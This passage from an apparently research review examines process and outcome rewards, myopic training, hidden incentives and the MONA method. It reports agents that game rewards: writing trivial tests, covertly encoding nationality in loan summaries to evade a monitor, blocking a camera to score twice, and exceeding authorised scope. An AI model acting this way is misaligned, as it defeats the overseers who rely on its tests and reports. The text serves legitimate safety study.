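Cheng and colleagues also provide one of the most direct comparisons of process and outcome rewards. They trained a process-reward model on OpenAI's human labels, then used about 8,000 MATH problems for reinforcement learning under three conditions: process rewards only, answer checking only, and process rewards with answer checking on a tenth of the problems. The table gives the average over five mathematics benchmarks:

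| Starting model | Before training | Process rewards | Answer checking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Process rewards matched answer checking, and runs that used them reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. Combining the two worked best for all three models. But these scores are for the best saved version of each model, so they don't show the later failures of the process-only runs. The largest gain also depends mostly on AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 problems. AMC23 accounted for 4.5 of the 5 points by which the combination beat answer checking for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the other four benchmarks, the lead averaged 0.6 points.

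*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) tested six ways to split the reward on logical-reasoning tasks between matching a reference line of reasoning and getting the final answer right. When only the answer was rewarded, models became worse at abductive tasks, which ask for an explanation of given facts, than they had been before reinforcement learning. Giving the reasoning a weight of 0.2 was enough to undo this decline under both data mixtures tested. These results suggest that accurate process rewards can help, but they are weaker evidence that developers can obtain such rewards, because most real problems have no reference reasoning to match.

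DeepSeek trained R1 without process-reward models, which its report lists as an unsuccessful attempt. The report gives three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, checking whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels don't scale. Third, using a learned judge tends to lead to reward hacking, and retraining the judge takes extra resources and complicates training. The later failures in Cheng and colleagues' process-only runs support DeepSeek's concern about hacking, although their combined runs suggest that a modest amount of answer checking can reduce it.

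PRIME, which Ganqu Cui and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids step labels. It trains a second language model to judge whole responses as correct or incorrect, and defines the judgement through log-probabilities. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the judgement splits into a reward for each one:

$$r_t=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid c_t)}$$

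Here π_φ is the second model, π_ref is a fixed reference model, c_t is the text before token y_t, and β sets the scale. These rewards are called implicit process rewards because no one labels the individual steps. Training the second model still requires checked answers. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the PRIME model averaged 48.9, compared with 48.3 for their own answer-checking run from the same starting model. The two runs differed in more than the reward, so this comparison is weak evidence that the implicit rewards caused the improvement.

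### The statistical dispute

Step labels would be easier to justify if learning from outcomes required far more data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that, in one setting, it doesn't. Their learner has a fixed set of N recorded attempts, each H steps long, and knows only the total reward of each. It looks for step rewards whose sums best match these totals, then uses them as if someone had supplied them. If two attempts differ in a single step and only one succeeds, for example, the difference in reward must come from that step. With high probability, the error in a policy's estimated reward is at most of order

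$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where |ℛ| is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the allowed probability of failure. C measures coverage, meaning how much more often the policy takes some action in some state than the recorded attempts do. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in H.

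Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. Guo considers a learner that must judge whether a chain of n reasoning steps reaches the right answer, and claims that it needs about n/ln n times as many examples if it sees only final answers instead of step labels. The ratio is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The claim requires "chain non-redundancy", which means that some of the possible reasoners produce the same answers by different intermediate steps. The learner then needs step labels to identify which of these reasoners produced a chain.

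Both results can hold because Jia and colleagues' result ignores polynomial factors, and n/ln n grows no faster than a polynomial. Their bound implies that keeping the error fixed may take a number of attempts proportional to H³, or 8,000 times as many for 20 steps as for one. A sevenfold difference is small by comparison, but it could decide whether a developer can afford the labels. The results also concern different tasks, since Jia and colleagues' learner produces a policy from attempts with good coverage, while Guo's produces a judge.

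Neither result settles the practical question. In text generation, the state is the entire text so far, so only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. C is then as large as the greatest ratio between a whole response's probability under a policy and its probability under the process that generated the recorded attempts. This ratio can grow exponentially with length. If the policy makes each token in a 1,000-token response 1% more probable, the ratio is about 21,000. The same weak coverage would limit a learner with step rewards, so the comparison still holds, but the guarantee may be too loose to use.

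Guo's ratio doesn't follow from the two bounds in the theorem as stated. For T examples, the bounds on the error differ only in that one has a factor of ln T where the other has ln(T/n). With 10,000 examples and 20 steps, these logarithms are 9.2 and 6.2, so their ratio is 1.5, while n/ln n is 6.7. Guo reports a measured ratio of 4.8 on MATH, where the predicted ratio for an average solution is 5.4. This is some evidence that step labels save data when training a judge, but the exact n/ln n law needs a clearer proof.

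### Learning to judge steps from outcomes

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026) reduces the need for step labels in another way. It trains a language model as a judge that reads a problem and a solution, reasons about them, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. The step labels are not rewarded directly, but a judge that checks the steps properly is more likely to reach the right verdict, so training also reinforces careful checking.

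They tested this on ProcessBench, which asks a judge to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The F1 score balances performance on flawed and correct solutions:

| Judge | Labels used to train it | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME's first-stage step scorer | Outcomes | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B reward model | Human step labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before training as a judge | None | 60.3 |
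| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, after training as a judge | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | None | 87.9 |

The models differ in many ways, so the rise from 60.3 to 85.2 is the cleanest comparison. The 3,200 outcomes contain at most 3,200 bits of information, too little to teach a model to check mathematics from scratch. Training more likely taught the model to use knowledge it already had. When Fan and colleagues removed the written reasoning from another version of the model, its step judgement improved by only 0.7 points.

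They also derive when this kind of learning should work. Let D be the correct verdict, Y the correct step labels, Z the judge's written reasoning and R its internal representation before it starts reasoning. Then

$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side measures how much information the reasoning contains about the step labels. It must be large if the verdict is hard to guess without reasoning, the judge's error rate P_e is low, and the step labels nearly determine the verdict. A shortcut can break the first condition by making the verdict easy to guess. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept improving at verdicts during training, but its step judgement peaked early and then declined.

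Training the judge to assess steps better only slightly improved its choice of answers. When it picked the best of eight solutions, accuracy averaged 72.8% before training and 73.3% after. Fan and colleagues' main experiments don't use the step labels to train a policy, so it remains open whether the judge's scores would stay reliable if a policy were learning to raise them.

The gains were smaller on agent tasks, where accuracy in finding the first wrong step rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. A wrong step in a derivation usually makes the answer wrong, but an agent can fail because it gathered too little evidence or never took a necessary action, and then the record may contain no clearly wrong step.

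## Risks of optimising over a longer horizon

When training scores an action by its later effects, it can reward behaviour the designer did not intend. An agent may raise its later score by gathering evidence before it answers, as the designer intends, but it may also do so by steering toward easier inputs or making it harder for the grader to spot a bad result. The update reinforces all three because it depends only on the later score.

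Next-token training on existing text rewards none of them, because the model's choices change neither its later inputs nor the text that scores it.

Suppose a chat assistant receives a rating after each of two turns. If it attempts a user's hard question, the ratings average 0.6 and then 0.3. If it talks the user into asking an easier question, they average 0.5 and then 0.9. With a discount factor of 0, training favours attempting the hard question, by 0.6 to 0.5. With a discount factor of 1, it favours switching to the easier one, by 1.4 to 0.9. The preference changes at a discount factor of about 0.17, so even a short horizon can be enough to favour avoiding the hard question.

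### The 2020 test for hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change the distribution of their own inputs. For example, a news recommender that has to predict clicks can become more accurate by learning what its users like, or by making them more predictable. The paper calls an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner behaves as if it did not, and examines whether changing the training procedure could reveal it.

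In their simplest reinforcement-learning test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current and previous actions:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's reward by 1, so it increases the discounted return only if the discount factor is above 0.5. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0, so the agent should have learned to defect, and with ordinary policy-gradient training it almost always did.

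They then added an outer loop called population-based training. It runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trained with a discount factor of 0, but large populations often ended up cooperating. A learner that was cooperating had usually cooperated in the previous round too, so it received the higher reward and the outer loop copied it.

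This happened even when the outer loop compared learners after every step, on that step's reward alone. An outer loop can therefore restore a long-horizon incentive without summing rewards over time, as long as a learner's current behaviour correlates with its past behaviour. In another experiment, an agent with no outer loop learned an average reward for each action, again with a discount factor of 0. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Whenever it switched to defecting, most of its defections followed earlier defections and earned −0.5, which made defecting look worse than it was.

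Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner gets the benefits of its actions. In most settings, this brought cooperation close to the level seen without an outer loop, but small populations with very frequent comparisons still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not work well in the simulated news recommender. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The simulation assumes that recommendations change users, so it shows only that an outer loop can strengthen this effect.

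Developers of language models also use outer loops. If a team trains with a discount factor of 0 but keeps the version whose users return most often, it selects for whatever makes users return. This selection pressure is probably much weaker than in the toy test, where the policy had a single parameter and the outer loop selected many times. Choosing one of five versions supplies at most 2.3 bits of information. But anyone who claims that training is myopic has to consider how the developer selects models and data, as well as the loss.

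### Steering tests on language models

In a late 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Murphy and Megan described a test for this kind of foresight in language models. A prompt told the model to choose at random between two answers, such as an obscene claim that the moon landing was fake (A) and a friendly offer of help (B). Murphy and Megan compared the probabilities of the letters "A" and "B", which are harmless in themselves. A model that avoids the letter in front of the offensive answer may be taking into account what it would have to write next.

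The experiment used 1,088 such prompts, plus 1,122 control prompts in which both answers were friendly or both offensive. Three of the four InstructGPT models steered away from the offensive answer, while the original GPT-3 models showed almost no preference. This is weaker evidence than the same number of independent prompts would give, because the prompts combined about 32 pairs of answers with about 25 templates.

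Murphy and Megan later concluded that the test can't show whether a model is non-myopic. The letter appears next to offensive text in the prompt, so a model could learn to avoid the letter for that reason alone, without anticipating anything. When they published, they were still working on a follow-up with prompts that imply the model will have to repeat the whole answer. They would count harder steering on those prompts as evidence of non-myopia.

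Commenters on the post questioned the definition. One pointed out that a pure next-token predictor would also steer if the prompt described an assistant that never says anything offensive. Another, Gwern, argued that GPT-3 already looks ahead when it chooses between "a" and "an". Someone replied that this was true, but that such foresight only helps to predict the article, and would count as non-myopic only if the model made a worse prediction now in order to make a better one later.

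The disagreement is partly about which of the three senses of "myopic" to use, but the first commenter's point would also weaken the follow-up. A model that imitates polite writers would avoid starting a sentence that ends in abuse, especially when it predicted that it would finish the sentence. Both kinds of training could therefore produce the behaviour that the follow-up tests for.

OpenAI trained most of these models by supervised fine-tuning, on examples written by people and on model responses that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. The loss for each token has a horizon of zero. But the labellers rated whole responses, so the selection acted as an outer loop, and an opening that tended to lead to offensive text would rarely have reached the training data.

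### How MONA works

In *MONA* ("myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) try to keep useful foresight while removing the reward for manipulating later steps. They target multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two actions to obtain an undeserved reward.

The method begins by dividing a task into steps that an overseer can judge, such as one response or one use of a tool. After each step, the overseer estimates how much it will help with the rest of the task, without seeing what actually happens next. Training then treats the step as a complete episode, so no later reward affects its score. In symbols, the agent learns to choose

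$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big[r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\big]$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the rewards that follow.

MONA therefore turns a long task into a series of response-level bandits, as COBALT does for programming. Unlike COBALT, it ignores later rewards even when an early action has lasting effects, and relies on the overseer to foresee those effects.

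Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Easy and thorough tests both earn 0.1 for being correct, but the program scores 1.0 on the easy tests and 0.7 on the thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the easy tests because they lead to a total reward of 1.1, compared with 0.8 for the thorough ones. Under MONA, both kinds of test earn 0.1, so training doesn't favour the easy ones.

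MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit within one step. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current step, for instance by making a bad action sound wise. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

### Results in three environments

Farquhar and colleagues ran the programming task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, using the same rewards for MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. They told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list already in order, then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. In plots of ten runs per method, the ordinary agent earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on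 hidden, good-quality tests.

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can earn an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

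The ordinary agent scored above the 0.4 limit without alerting the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances favourably for Welsh applicants and unfavourably for English ones, then used the tone to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, its performance fell sharply. MONA scored roughly at the limit, and the same change had little effect on its performance.

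The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in, for a reward of 1 each. Each move subtracts 0.01 from the reward and an episode lasts at most 50 moves, so the total penalty for moving is at most 0.5, which is less than the reward for the second box.

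With a horizon of one move and accurate approval, the agent did the task as intended. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good performance without hacking. In a variant where blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could optimise over longer horizons without hacking. Developers can't rely on longer horizons being safe, because nobody knows in advance how many steps the shortest hack takes.

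### Approval without observed outcomes

MONA fails if the overseer bases approval on what actually happens. In the loan task, one experiment passed each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the result of its decision as approval. Reward hacking returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy's decision. Process rewards that come from sampled continuations, such as the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues, have the same weakness. Measuring outcomes makes these rewards informative, but it also gives the agent an incentive to influence those outcomes.

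Even approval based on a prediction can bring the problem back if the predictor knows too much. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an overseer consults a prediction market. Traders who spot the hidden clue about nationality correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer approves the summary without knowing why the reward would be high. Approval therefore has to depend on whether the overseer understands why an action is good, as well as on its predicted reward.

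Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested approval from trained classifiers, which is closer to what a developer could afford. Heath first checked the original contrast using the released data, without repeating the full training runs:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
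| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is little evidence of safety, because an agent that seldom completes the task has few chances to hack it. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly one run per setting. One of the classifiers also predicts whether an action belongs to a hack, so training it requires someone who can recognise hacks, while MONA is meant for cases where nobody can.

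### The cost in performance

MONA can't teach an agent a good plan if the overseer doesn't see the plan's value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and only later recognised it as brilliant, so an overseer would probably have given it low approval. Go has an exact rule for who has won, so letting the program find such a move carried no risk. When the reward is imperfect, a strange plan that scores well may be brilliant or may exploit an error in the reward, and the overseer may not be able to tell which.

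The agent can still become better than its overseer. If the approval for an action is the reward an expert would go on to earn after it, then choosing the action with the highest approval at every step gives a policy at least as good as the expert's. This is a standard result in reinforcement learning. If the approval comes from the best possible policy, MONA finds that policy. Real approval will be worse than in either of these ideal cases.

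For language-model agents, MONA may lose some of what makes reinforcement learning over many turns useful. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) attributes most of the benefit of multi-turn training to carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, not to consistently better single actions. The advantage could shrink or reverse when agents had fewer turns. MONA need not lose all of this benefit, because an overseer could approve a sensible recovery step, but the overseer would have to recognise what the agent was recovering from.

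Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and for special cases where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking.

### Long-term aims without a long-term objective

A one-step objective does not reward long-term plans, but the model may have them anyway. During pretraining it learns to imitate people who pursue long-term goals, and developers may then train it to have a consistent character. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that such a character might hack rewards over several steps even though MONA gives it no incentive to do so. They also cite Richard Ngo, who argued in 2020 that a model trained myopically could still learn to optimise for something while it runs.

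In a Camera Dropbox experiment, MONA training started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the behaviour. This suggests that MONA can correct a bad habit when the overseer approves of better actions. But the approval was ideal and the agent was a small network on a grid, so the result is weak evidence about a language model that might behave well only during training.

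Shortening the horizon also gives no strict guarantee about behaviour. An agent may take the first step of a hack because that step looks good in itself, then find the rest within its short horizon. Farquhar and colleagues construct a task where an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. They consider it much less dangerous for an agent to find a hack by accident than for training to search for one. That seems right as long as successful hacks are rare and complicated.

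Developers already train agents on outcomes, which is the more immediate difficulty. *One Model, All Roles* (2026), for example, trains conversational agents by giving every token in every earlier turn credit for how the conversation ends. In 2026, developers and outside investigators reported agents that exceeded their authorised scope in pursuit of scores, but these reports do not show that a long horizon was the cause.

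Farquhar and colleagues advise against training over the full horizon with a monitor's score in the reward, unless the developer can tolerate hidden reasoning. In one run of the loan experiment, they accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The agent still conveyed nationality covertly, through the tone of its summary. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality. Removing the monitor from the reward may therefore not be enough to keep an agent's reasoning visible if the final outcome still rewards the information the agent hides.
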